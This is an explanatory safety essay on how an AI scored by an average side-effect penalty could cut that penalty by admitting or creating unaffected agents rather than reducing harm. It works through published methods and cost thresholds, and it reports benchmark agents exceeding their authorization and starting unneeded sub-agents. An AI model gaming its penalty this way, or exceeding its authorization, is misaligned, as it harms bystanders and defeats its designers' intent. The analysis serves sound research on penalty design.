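# Lowering an AI's average side-effect penalty by adding unaffected agents

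## How can adding agents lower a penalty for harm?

In AI safety, a side effect is a change that an AI system makes to its surroundings during a task but that the task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer doesn't want the vase broken, but an objective that mentions only the box gives everything else in the room zero weight, so the robot has reason to break things for even the smallest advantage in its task.

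AI agents that work with files and e-mail now cause side effects of this kind. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave leading coding agents 150 benign tasks. One asked for a script that merges a file into another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent avoided duplicates by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. Across the benchmark, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused the harm, so 37% is a poor guide to everyday use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers office work with e-mail, calendars and support tickets, again with built-in traps, such as two messages with the same subject. In 15.2% of runs the agent made a change that the user had not authorized, and in 7.6% of runs people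 outside the workspace could see the result.

The penalties discussed here are aimed at harm, and not every unauthorized act hurts someone. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, they did so about as often when no direct harm followed (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%).

The designer of the box-moving robot could subtract points for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list everything in a room that a robot might wreck. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studied a more general penalty. At each step the AI receives its task reward minus β times a measure of how far the world has moved from some reference state, where β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more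 flexible than a ban. A robot must break eggs to make an omelette, and a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them, but the little time saved by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

Penalties can change what a trained system does. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model on command-line tasks and subtracted points for each destructive command. Destructive commands fell from about 3.7 per run to 0.7, while the success rate stayed around 10%, which was low because the model was weak. When they trained with the penalty but no reward for the task, success fell to zero every time, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing. Li and Shi penalized particular commands that a rule could detect, which is simpler than penalizing losses to other people.

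### Bystanders, losses and baselines

Breaking a vase is bad mostly because someone wanted it intact. Amodei and colleagues made this point when they called side effects a proxy for negative externalities, or harms to others; if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) built on that remark by treating side effects as negative when they hinder other agents' future wellbeing or ability to act. In one of its simulations, agents share a kitchen. An AI rewarded only for its own task takes its salad ingredients and leaves the fridge open, so the remaining food spoils and the next agent cannot make its meal. An AI whose reward also depends on the next agent's prospects takes one extra step to close the door.

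The next agent in that kitchen is a bystander, meaning a person or software agent, other than the acting AI, whose losses the designer wants the penalty to count. A bystander's loss is how much worse off it is than in the baseline, the situation the designer compares against. Alamdari and colleagues measure how well off an agent is with a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards. If a student could expect 100 points of reward from cooking before the robot arrived and can expect none afterwards, the student's loss is 100.

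A loss is never negative, so if the robot leaves one student better off, that student's loss is 0 and can't offset another student's loss. Alamdari and colleagues show the difference this makes in a simulation where six agents, one of them the AI, want to play with the same doll. When the AI's reward included the average of how well off the agents would be, the best policy was to leave the doll near the majority. When the added reward fell if agents became worse off but didn't rise if they became better off, the best policy was to leave the doll where it had been, because moving it would have hurt agent 6.

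Designers can choose from several baselines. The simplest is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a toy sushi restaurant where a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an AI penalized for every departure from that state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Another baseline is what would have happened had the AI done nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses the value attained when nobody deploys the agent to separate beneficial from detrimental performance. The inaction baseline can cause a problem that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. An AI that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put the vase back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the AI. In the examples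 below, only the AI changes anything, so both baselines give the same losses.

One more choice remains once the designer has settled on a baseline and a measure of loss, and that is whose losses go into the sum. The counted population is the set of agents over which the penalty takes its average. Write L for the total loss of everyone in it and n for the number of agents it contains. An average-based penalty is then

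penalty = β × L / n

Krakovna and colleagues trace the bad incentives in their examples to either the baseline or the measure of deviation from it. The problem with averaging can appear even when the baseline is sensible and each loss is correct, because it comes from n, the number of agents in the average.

### Ten bystanders and one victim

Suppose ten bystanders are present and the AI causes one of them a loss of 100 and the other nine no loss. The average loss is 10, so with β set to 1, the AI's penalty is 10. If the AI also adds ten agents who lose nothing, the total loss is still 100, but it is now averaged over twenty agents, so the penalty falls to 5. Adding ninety such agents instead would lower it to 1.

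| Agents added | Agents counted | Total loss | Average loss | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Newcomers are agents who join the counted population because of what the AI does. Dilution is a fall in the average that comes from adding newcomers rather than from reducing anyone's loss. The AI could also have lowered the average from 10 to 5 by halving the damage to the victim, and the penalty would have been the same. The designer included the penalty so that the AI would look for ways to do less harm, but the AI can lower it just as much by adding agents.

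The lower penalty can change what the AI chooses to do. If the harmful act is a shortcut worth 6 points of task reward, a penalty of 10 deters it and a penalty of 5 does not. (This leaves out the resources that adding agents usually takes.) Adding agents also lowers the penalty for further harm. Each additional point of loss to a bystander adds a tenth of a point to the penalty when the average covers ten agents, but only a hundredth when it covers a hundred. This applies to harming any of the original ten, including the nine whom the AI has so far left alone.

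An AI can add agents by creating them or by admitting agents who already exist. Software routinely creates agents, as when an office assistant starts several helper programs to sort a mailbox. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users report, has a category for delegation beyond what the user allowed, which includes starting unnecessary sub-agents. The category has only 42 cases (0.6%), and nothing in it suggests that the agents were trying to lower a penalty, but it does show that today's systems can create agents without being asked. Helper programs could lower the average penalty only if the designer's rule counts them.

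An AI can add agents to the average by admitting existing people rather than creating new ones. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a university dormitory. Suppose ten students share the kitchen and the robot has ruined one student's food. If the penalty averages over everyone with access to the kitchen, the robot can halve it by unlocking the door for ten students from another floor, without helping the student whose food it ruined.

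Added agents can lose nothing for different reasons. Some are unaffected by the particular harm. A student from the other floor who only comes in to make tea has no food in the fridge, so the student loses nothing when the food spoils, but would lose something if the kettle broke. Others are easily satisfied. Their goals are met in almost any state, so their value is always high. An example is a visitor who only wants a glass of tap water. In the standard case, each kind of agent adds 1 to n and 0 to L. Over a longer period, the visitor is more useful to a careless robot, because the visitor's loss stays near zero through almost any later accident as well.

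Agents that the AI creates do not exist in the baseline, so there is no earlier state to compare them with. In the standard case, their loss is zero. A designer could decide otherwise, but zero is the natural reading of "no worse off than before".

### Why average at all

Adding unaffected agents would not lower a penalty based on the total, because L is 100 in every row of the table. Designers still have two decent reasons to divide by n.

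One reason to average is that the total penalty grows with the number of people affected. Suppose a noisy repair takes 1 point from everyone in a building and gives the AI 20. With ten people in the building, the total loss is 10 and the average is 1. In a second building with ten thousand people, the total is 10,000 and the average is still 1. If the designer tunes β on the small group and penalizes the total, the AI will do the repair in the first building but not in the second, where it will also avoid most other acts that affect many people. The inaction that Li and Shi saw under a pure penalty is roughly what one should expect when a penalty is much larger than the task reward. Averaging keeps the penalty in the same range in both buildings, so one β can work for both. Krakovna and colleagues also use an average in their measure, relative reachability, but they take it over states of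 the world rather than agents. They add up how much harder each state has become for the AI to reach, counting zero where it has become no harder, and divide by the number of all states.

Averaging has a drawback even when nobody adds agents. A repair that disturbs ten thousand people is arguably a thousand times worse than one that disturbs ten, but the average doesn't reflect the difference. Similarly, if one person in a crowd of ten thousand loses 100 points, the penalty rises by only 0.01. An AI that adds enough unaffected agents can make harm to one person count just as little.

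The other reason for averaging is uncertainty about who will be affected. If each of n bystanders is equally likely to be picked, the expected loss of the one picked is the sum of every loss times 1/n, which is L/n again. In the standard case, a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 gives an expected loss of 10. This suits a designer who knows who might be affected but not who will be. In a simulation by Alamdari and colleagues, the AI borrows the key to a mail room and must then leave it somewhere for five other agents, without knowing which of them will want a package next. It gives each the same probability. The nearest room is open to two of the five, another room to four, and the common area, which is furthest away, to all. As the experimenters raised the weight on others from 1 to 5 to 25, the AI left the key in the first room, then the second, then the common area. Here the average has the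 desired effect of pushing the AI to leave fewer agents unable to reach the key.

Both reasons depend on losses being on a common scale, so that 100 points mean the same for each bystander. The standard case assumes such a scale, but Alamdari and colleagues list this issue among their limitations because different agents may gain rewards at very different scales.

### Who is on the list

The random-bystander reading also makes the problem easier to see. After ninety unaffected newcomers arrive, the expected loss of an agent chosen at random from all one hundred is 1, while the expected loss of one chosen from the original ten is still 10. Both averages are correct, but they are taken over different groups.

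Let A be the list of agents that the designer writes down before the AI acts, and let B be the agents who are present after it has acted. The designer can average over either:

fixed list: β × (total loss of the agents in A) / (number of agents in A)

outcome-dependent list: β × (total loss of the agents in B) / (number of agents in B)

With the fixed list, adding ninety newcomers changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the penalty stays at 10. The AI can lower it only by reducing somebody's loss. With the outcome-dependent list, the AI's actions affect the denominator, and adding the newcomers lowers the penalty to 1.

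An AI can dilute an average penalty by adding unaffected agents if the designer fixes only the rule for who counts, and not the list of members. For example, the rule "everyone with access to the kitchen" can stay unchanged in the code and still cover ten students before the robot unlocks the door and twenty afterwards. The designer can prevent this by fixing the list, either by name or as of a date that has already passed, before the AI can influence who is on it.

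## Do published methods leave room for dilution?

The main published methods for making an AI consider other people don't allow the AI to change who is counted, but several would after a small modification. The method closest to an average-based penalty, which Alamdari and colleagues used in the kitchen, doll and mail-room simulations, would need only one of its inputs changed.

### The reward for a considerate AI

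Alamdari and colleagues train a single AI by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The other agents behave in fixed ways and act only after the AI has finished, like students who come into the kitchen once the robot chef has left. At each step the AI receives

α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′)

and at the last step it receives

α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′) + γ × α₂ × F(𝒱, P, s′)

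Here r₁ is the AI's own task reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. The discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the AI's own reward and the others' prospects, respectively. The AI ignores everyone else if α₂ is 0 and ignores its own task if α₁ is 0.

The last term, F, is a single number for how well the AI has left things for the others. To calculate it, the designer supplies a finite set 𝒱 of value functions that the others might have, and a probability P(V) for each value function V in the set. Alamdari and colleagues give three ways to combine them, where s₀ is the starting state:

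expected return: F = sum of P(V) × V(s′)

worst case: F = the lowest V(s′) among value functions with P(V) above zero

negative change: F = sum of P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀))

In the doll simulation, the worst-case formula makes the AI leave the doll where the furthest agent's walk to it is as short as possible. Adding contented agents can't raise the formula's score, because the score is a minimum and depends only on the worst-off agent.

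The expected-return and negative-change formulas are both weighted averages, because the probabilities P(V) add up to 1. The negative-change formula is also an average-based penalty in disguise. The lower of V(s′) and V(s₀) is the starting value minus any loss, so

F = (weighted average of starting values) − (weighted average of losses)

If the set and its probabilities stay the same, the AI can't affect the first part, so it can raise F only by reducing losses. With one value function for each of n bystanders and equal probabilities, the second part is L/n, and γ × α₂ does the work of β. Suppose each of the ten bystanders in the standard case starts with a value of 100. When the victim's value drops to 0, F drops from 100 to 90, and the difference of 10 is the average loss. (If the membership can change, the first part can change too, and the AI then has a reason to prefer newcomers with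 high values.)

Alamdari and colleagues point out that they don't have to commit to a number of agents, because the set of value functions, 𝒱, could contain one per agent, every value function that a single agent might have, or something in between. If the robot chef knows that one student will come in, and that the student is equally likely to want salad or toast, then 𝒱 has two members even though there is only one bystander. Dividing by the number of people makes no sense in that case. Dilution is possible only when each value function stands for an agent and the probabilities depend on the number of agents.

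In the published method, the distribution P is an input that the AI cannot alter. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Alamdari and colleagues say that where they needed the other agents' value functions, they trained those agents first, used the results to fill in the distribution, and only then trained the acting AI. An AI that let ten more students into the kitchen would not dilute its penalty, because the newcomers would not be in the distribution. To make dilution possible, a designer would have to replace the supplied P with a rule such as "equal probability for everyone present when the AI finishes".

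### Where the AI leaves the key

The mail-room simulation shows what such a rule would do. The AI loses a point for every step it takes before it leaves the key for the other five agents, A to E. Here Alamdari and colleagues use a variant of their reward that counts abilities instead of values, so F is the share of agents who can get to the key: 40% if it is left in Room 1 (only C and D), 80% in Room 2 (everyone but E) and 100% in the Common Area. This amounts to penalizing the average loss, where each agent who can't get the key has a loss of 1.

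The AI's published choices show roughly how far apart the rooms are. Both γ and α₁ are 1 in this experiment. Carrying the key to Room 2 instead of Room 1 raises F by 0.4, so it is worth α₂ × 0.4 points to the AI. The AI didn't make the extra walk for 0.4 points, when α₂ was 1, but did for 2 points, when α₂ was 5. The walk therefore lowers its score by between 0.4 and 2 points, so it is one step long, or two if the AI was indifferent. The calculation below assumes one step.

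Now suppose that the AI can admit m newcomers who may enter every room, and that P is uniform over everyone present at the end. With α₂ at 5, the share who can reach the key is (2 + m)/(5 + m) in Room 1 and (4 + m)/(5 + m) in Room 2. Taking the key to Room 2 is then worth

5 × 2/(5 + m) = 10/(5 + m)

points, which is more than the one-point walk only when m is below 5. Five newcomers make the AI indifferent, and with six or more it leaves the key in Room 1.

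| Newcomers | Can reach key in Room 1 | Can reach key in Room 2 | Value of going to Room 2 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% | 2.00 | Room 2 |
| 3 | 63% | 88% | 1.25 | Room 2 |
| 5 | 70% | 90% | 1.00 | Indifferent |
| 6 | 73% | 91% | 0.91 | Room 1 |
| 15 | 85% | 95% | 0.50 | Room 1 |

With the key in Room 1, three of the original five agents (A, B and E) can't collect their packages, two more than if the AI had gone to Room 2. Yet the score in the bottom row looks better than in the original experiment, because 85% of agents can reach the key instead of 80%. The AI also scores higher with six newcomers and the key in Room 1. It gets 3.64 points for the others' access, compared with 3 if it goes to Room 2 and admits nobody (4 points minus 1 for the extra step). It would therefore give up as much as 0.64 points to let the six in.

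Assuming that the walk takes one step is cautious. If it takes two, the AI is indifferent without any newcomers, and adding one newcomer is enough to change its choice.

A slightly different calculation needs no assumption about distances. Adding m agents who can go anywhere multiplies the weight on each of the original five by 5/(5 + m). The new agents' own contribution is the same for every room, so it doesn't affect the choice. For the original five, the result is the same as if the designer had lowered α₂ from 5 to 25/(5 + m), so an AI that can add agents under this rule can in effect lower its own caring coefficient. With twenty new agents, the effective coefficient is 1, the value at which the AI left the key in Room 1 in the original experiment.

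The number of newcomers needed to stop a considerate act depends on how much the act helps others relative to the reward the AI gives up. In another simulation in the 2021 draft, two agents share the only key to a factory. Returning the key lowers the AI's reward from −24 to −25 and raises the other agent's from −123 to −33. The AI gives up 1 point and the other agent gains 90, so the AI returns the key whenever its coefficient is above 1/90. If the coefficient were 0.5 and the designer divided it by the number of other agents, the AI would keep returning the key until more than 44 newcomers with no use for it had joined. The Room 2 walk was a closer decision, so six newcomers were enough to end it.

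### Why a designer might recompute the probabilities

Designers might unintentionally give an AI control over its own penalty by keeping P up to date. The draft suggests that a distribution could come from watching the environment, getting to know it over time, simulation, or crowdsourcing. The first two involve observation, and a robot that works in the same building for months would need fresh observations from time to time. If the robot had unlocked the door in March, an estimate made in April would include the people who came through it.

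The April estimate would also be correct, because once six more people can get to the key, the next person to want a package is less likely to be A, B or E. The updated distribution is a better forecast than the old one, and Alamdari and colleagues warn that an inaccurate distribution may lead to behavior that fails to accommodate others or harms them. The problem arises when the designer also uses the forecast as penalty weights. An AI could instead use the new probabilities to predict who will come in and the old ones to decide how much each person's loss matters. The published method uses one P for both, which causes no problem as long as P is fixed.

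### One coefficient for each agent

Alamdari and colleagues also have a version that names the agents. It numbers them, with the AI as agent 1, and gives each agent i a coefficient αᵢ. At the end of the task the AI receives its own reward plus

γ × sum over agents of αᵢ × (expected value of s′ for agent i)

The formula still averages over what each agent might want, but it adds across agents, with no division by their number.

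In their example, three agents are heading for the same exit. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points when someone walks through it. If the AI's coefficient for agent 2 is 0, the AI walks through the garden. If it is 1, the AI goes around. If it is 10, the AI gives up 50 points to build a fence, which makes agent 3 go around too. The fence is worthwhile because agent 3's damage would otherwise reduce the AI's score by 10 × 20 = 200 points.

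Adding a hundred agents who never go near the garden would leave that 200 unchanged. If the designer divided the sum by the number of other agents, the damage would count for 100 points with two other agents and 40 with five, so adding three would be enough to make the AI give up the fence. Adding unaffected agents can't dilute the penalty in the published version with separate coefficients, but that version doesn't protect anyone for whom the designer hasn't set a coefficient.

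In their 2024 restatement, Alamdari and colleagues add the option of giving larger coefficients to agents with lower expected returns, following a measure called the generalized Gini. Under this rule, the AI's actions influence the coefficients because those actions affect who is badly off. A well-off newcomer would get a small coefficient. Whether adding it shrinks the victim's coefficient depends on whether the designer makes the coefficients add up to a fixed total.

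### Hibbard's fixed list of humans

The danger of letting an AI choose its own population appears in an earlier proposal, which concerns how well off people are and not how much they have lost. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI that first learns a model of human society and then uses it to choose actions. To judge a possible future, the AI asks its model of each person to rate that future between 0 and 1. The AI's utility is

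(sum of the ratings by everyone in D) / (number of people in D)

where D is the set of humans alive when the designers create the acting AI. The designers can write D down as an explicit list. Hibbard gives the reason for not using the people alive in the future being judged: it avoids motivating the AI "to create new humans whose utility functions are more easily maximized".

Hibbard fixes people's values as well as the list. The AI evaluates the future by each person's current values, because it could otherwise raise its score by changing the people. One of the book's illustrations shows an AI operating on a person's brain so that the person rewards it whether or not it helps. A fixed list alone wouldn't prevent this, since the person is on the list before and after the operation.

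People who die in the predicted future stay in D with a rating of zero. If the AI dropped them from the calculation, it could raise the average by causing the deaths of people who give low ratings. This would change the average by removing people instead of adding them, as dilution does. In the standard case, removing the victim from the count lowers the average loss from 10 to 0, which no number of newcomers could do.

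Hibbard doesn't want the list D to stay fixed, because people would come to regard a world governed by their ancestors' values as a catastrophe. He suggests that the current members of D could periodically decide by consensus who belongs in it, and might include new kinds of beings. The update is part of the AI's design, not an action the AI chooses to increase its utility. The AI plans using the current D, so it gains nothing by creating people who might join later.

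Hibbard's design takes away the AI's motive for adding people. But if the list still grows when it is updated, each rating counts for less, and the AI has less reason than before to look after each person on it, including the original members.

### Averages over tasks instead of people

A designer can also avoid counting people. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues reward an AI for staying able to do other tasks later. Each future task is to reach one particular state of the world. The AI's value for that task is the discount factor γ raised to the number of steps it would need, so the value is close to 1 for a nearby state and 0 for one the AI can no longer reach. If the AI breaks a vase, it loses the reward for every future task that requires an intact vase.

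The extra reward is β times the average of these values over all possible goal states, weighted equally. In a later refinement, the AI gets credit for a task only to the extent that it could also have done the task after following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In a deterministic world, where each action has one possible outcome, this method counts the lower of two values, as the negative-change formula does. Alamdari and colleagues show that the two rewards are identical in such a world if nothing is discounted, the baseline is the starting state, and the value functions are the AI's own.

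This average divides by a large number of states, but the AI can't change that number. Its actions move the world from one state to another without affecting which states are possible. A kitchen with ten students and a kitchen with twenty are both counted from the start, so unlocking the door doesn't increase the divisor. A designer who models the world in finer detail will give each state less weight, but Krakovna and colleagues set β afterwards, at the highest value that still lets the AI finish its task.

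The drawback is that the AI preserves its own future abilities, which may differ from those of the people around it. Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a kitchen where cooking with peanuts contaminates the surfaces. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for most cooks, but a cook with a peanut allergy needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. An AI with a reward modelled on the future-task method only cleaned because it had no allergy itself, so the next agent, which had one, couldn't cook. An AI that used the next agent's value function disinfected the kitchen.

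*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes a penalty that averages all the negative changes an action causes across a set of value functions for situations the agent imagines. The changes are measured against what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step. The total is divided by the number of imagined value functions, so adding another person doesn't by itself reduce the penalty.

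### Recent work with several people

Some recent work measures harm to bystanders without including it in the AI's objective. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study an assistant that serves one user while one bystander shares the space. They measure empowerment, or how much a person's actions influence what happens next. The bystander's loss is the empowerment they would have had with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, minus what they have with the trained one. In simulated grid worlds, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the conditions.

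The assistant in Yang and colleagues' paper maximizes only the user's empowerment. They mention an objective that would add a weighted term for the bystander's empowerment, but they don't study it. Their setup always has one user and one bystander, so they never have to choose between a total and an average. A hospital would face that choice if it used such an objective for a nurse's robot on a ward full of patients.

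Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do combine many people, and they don't use an average. They measure a person's power in bits, so that someone who can reliably bring about any one of 8 outcomes has 3 bits. They then combine everyone's power as

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power))

where P is now the score for the whole group and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. One of their axioms requires that adding an "all powerful" person leaves the score unchanged.

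The AI can't make up for harming one person by bringing in more people, because every newcomer adds to the sum and so lowers the score, however slightly. When ξ is 1, each person adds one divided by their number of options. Ten people with 8 options each give a sum of 1.25 and a score of −0.32. If the AI takes away all but one of one person's options, that person's term rises from 1/8 to 1 and the score falls to −1.09. Ten newcomers with 1,024 options each would leave the score at about −1.09, and ten with 8 options each would lower it to −1.75.

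An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), also uses a sum. It requires "independence of unconcerned agents", which means that people whose power is the same in two outcomes shouldn't affect which outcome ranks higher. That condition alone wouldn't rule out dilution, because an average over a fixed group also satisfies it. The sum prevents dilution because it isn't divided by the number of people. The 2025 paper's learning experiment involved one robot and one human, so it didn't test the formula on a group.

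Both versions take the set of people as given. If the AI could influence who is in it, the sum would give it a different bad incentive. In the example above, removing the victim from the set would raise the score from −1.09 to −0.17, higher than it was before the AI did any harm. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics, and of who counts as human, to arise when such a system operates on a very large scale.

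## When does adding agents pay?

To add agents, an AI usually has to give up something, such as time it could have spent on its task. Under an outcome-dependent list, the AI gains by adding agents whenever the reduction in its penalty is worth more than what it gives up.

### The saving and the cost

Suppose n bystanders have lost L points in total, and the AI adds m newcomers who lose μ points each on average. The newcomers add mμ to the total loss and m to the number of agents counted:

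average before: L / n

average after: (L + mμ) / (n + m)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

fall in the average = m × (L/n − μ) / (n + m)

The average loss falls by the newcomers' share of the enlarged group, m/(n + m), times the gap between the old average loss and the newcomers' average loss. When ten unaffected agents join the ten bystanders of the standard case, their share is a half and the gap is 10, so the average falls by 5. Halving the average always takes as many unaffected newcomers as there were bystanders, so a hospital with a thousand bystanders would need a thousand newcomers.

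The penalty falls by β times as much, so adding the newcomers pays when

β × m × (L/n − μ) / (n + m) > cost of adding them

If the newcomers lose nothing and each costs c points of task reward, setting m to 1 gives the condition for the first one:

βL / (n(n + 1)) > c

In the standard case, where β is 1, the left side is 100/110, or about 0.91. The AI would therefore add an eleventh agent if doing so meant giving up 0.9 points, but not if it meant giving up 1 point.

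Later newcomers save less, because each joins a larger group.

| Newcomer | Agents counted afterwards | Penalty afterwards | Saving from this newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 | 9.09 | 0.91 |
| 2nd | 12 | 8.33 | 0.76 |
| 10th | 20 | 5.00 | 0.26 |
| 11th | 21 | 4.76 | 0.24 |
| 90th | 100 | 1.00 | 0.0101 |
| 91st | 101 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Suppose adding each agent loses the AI c points. If the first agent would lower the penalty by less than c, so would every later one, and the AI adds none. Otherwise it keeps adding agents until the next would lower the penalty by less than c. It stops after ten agents if c is 0.25, and after ninety if c is 0.01.

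A formula for the stopping point is easier to derive if N, the final number of agents counted, can be a fraction. The AI wants to minimize the remaining penalty plus the cost of the newcomers:

combined cost = βL/N + c(N − n)

As N grows, the first term falls at the rate βL/N² and the second rises at the rate c. The combined cost is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

best final population: N = √(βL/c)

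At that point βL/N and cN both equal √(βLc), so

lowest combined cost = 2√(βLc) − cn

These formulas apply only if √(βL/c) is larger than n. If it isn't, the AI adds nobody and pays the ordinary penalty, βL/n.

### The price of a harmful act

A harmful act is worthwhile to the AI if it earns more task reward than the lowest possible total of the side-effect penalty and the points spent on adding agents. If the AI can't add agents, the standard harm has to earn more than 10 points. The table shows how this threshold changes as adding each agent takes fewer points.

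| Cost of each newcomer | Newcomers added | Remaining penalty | Spent on newcomers | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.04 | 40 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The victim loses 100 points in every row. If newcomers are free and unlimited, there is no best number to add, and the AI can bring the threshold arbitrarily close to zero by adding more.

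If the AI loses 0.25 points for each newcomer it adds, these deductions and the remaining average side-effect penalty total at least 7.5 points, which is more than the 6 points the shortcut is worth. The AI takes the shortcut only if the deduction is less than about 0.135 points per newcomer, and it then adds at least seventeen newcomers.

The thresholds also show how much reward the AI will give up to undo a side effect. Suppose the robot chef has already ruined a student's food and could replace it by giving up 5 points of its own reward. If the list of agents is fixed, it replaces the food, because that removes a penalty of 10. It still replaces the food if each added agent reduces its reward by 0.25, since it would lose 7.5 in total by adding agents instead. If each added agent reduces its reward by only 0.01, it leaves the student without food and adds ninety agents, losing 1.9 in total,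 including the remaining penalty.

### Larger harms get a larger discount

The value of each newcomer is proportional to the total loss L, so an AI that has done more harm has more reason to add agents. The next table varies only L, with ten bystanders, β = 1 and a cost of 0.25 per newcomer.

| Total loss | Newcomers added | Penalty without newcomers | Lowest combined cost | Share of the original penalty |
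|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 400 | 30 | 40 | 17.5 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 190 | 1,000 | 97.5 | 10% |

When the list of agents is fixed, the penalty is proportional to the loss. When the AI can add agents, the combined cost grows roughly with the square root of the loss, so quadrupling the harm only a little more than doubles the combined cost. Adding even one agent isn't worthwhile if the total loss is below 27.5, so the AI still receives the full penalty for small harms. The percentage reduction is largest for the worst harms.

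The same is true of β, because the formulas contain only the product βL. If a designer notices that the AI is careless and quadruples β, the threshold for the standard harm rises from 7.5 to 17.5, when it should have risen from 10 to 40.

A second harm also adds less to the AI's combined loss than the first, because the newcomers added for the first harm are still in the average. If the AI goes on to take 100 points from another bystander, the combined loss rises from 7.5 to 11.6, an increase of 4.1. A third victim adds 3.2. With a fixed list of agents, each victim would have added 10.

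If nobody has lost anything, L is 0 and adding unaffected agents leaves the penalty at 0. An AI that does no harm therefore has no reason to spend anything on newcomers. (A level-based score is different, because contented newcomers can raise it even when nobody has lost anything.)

This makes the problem easy to miss in testing. In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive as a reason, other than the task, to depart from a default such as doing nothing. They check for one by setting the task reward to zero and asking whether any policy would earn more of the extra reward than the default does. An average-based penalty passes this test if the baseline is inaction, because doing nothing causes no loss. The penalty is then already zero, and adding agents cannot lower it. The AI has a reason to add agents only when a task reward makes some harmful act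 attractive.

### Newcomers who lose something

Adding agents lowers the average loss even if the AI harms them, as long as they lose less, on average, than the existing bystanders. Suppose ten students join the standard case and the robot makes each of them lose 4 points. The total loss rises from 100 to 140, but the average falls from 10 to 7. The robot has harmed ten more people but receives a smaller penalty, which resembles a known objection to average utilitarianism.

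Harmed newcomers are less useful to the AI. The average can be rewritten as

average after = μ + (L − nμ) / N

so it never falls below μ, however many agents join. The best population is the same as before with L − nμ in place of L, or √(β(L − nμ)/c). For newcomers who lose 4 points and cost 0.25 each, this is between 15 and 16. Five or six newcomers bring the combined cost down to 9.25, which is barely worth doing. At 0.01 each, about 68 newcomers bring it down to 5.4.

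The same formula covers crowding. If newcomers lose nothing themselves but get in other people's way, μ is the total loss that each newcomer causes to the rest. Suppose each student who comes into the kitchen makes the ten original bystanders wait longer for the stove, and each bystander loses half a point as a result. With ten newcomers, each original bystander loses 5 more points. The total loss rises to 150, but the average over twenty people falls to 7.5, even though all ten people the penalty originally protected are worse off than they would have been without the newcomers.

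### Limits and bulk admission

Space in the kitchen limits how many newcomers the AI can add. If that limit, M, is less than the number it would otherwise choose, the AI adds M newcomers. When the newcomers are unaffected, this lowers the penalty by the fraction M/(n + M). Adding five lowers the penalty by a third, to 6.7, in the standard case, but by less than 5% in a group of a hundred bystanders. A limit that seems low can therefore still leave a small group poorly protected.

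The number of points an AI loses per newcomer isn't always constant either. A robot that unlocks a door performs one action whether one student is waiting outside or ten. If the robot loses 3 points by unlocking the door, it isn't worth doing for one student, who would lower the robot's penalty by 0.91, but it is for ten, who would lower it by 5. The condition for the first newcomer therefore can't determine whether to take an action that admits a whole group. The AI has to compare the points it loses by acting with the reduction in penalty from the group.

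### Penalties that continue after the harm

The calculations so far assume that the AI is penalized only once. The 2018 penalty of Krakovna and colleagues applies at every step, so an AI that does lasting harm early on keeps being penalized until the task ends. If the added agents stay, they lower the penalty at each of those steps, but the AI has to add them only once.

Over T steps, the AI therefore compares c with T times the usual saving, which is equivalent to dividing c by T. Suppose the standard harm lasts for 25 steps and c is 0.25 points per newcomer. Dividing c by 25 gives 0.01, so the AI adds ninety agents instead of ten. It loses 22.5 points for adding them and 25 points in penalties, at 1 per step, for a total of 47.5. Without newcomers, it would have lost 250.

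Agents that need food, computing or supervision also reduce the AI's score at every step. If each added agent takes away k points per step on top of c, the loss per agent averages c/T + k points per step, and a longer task reduces only c/T. When k is 0.25, the AI adds at most ten agents however long the task lasts.

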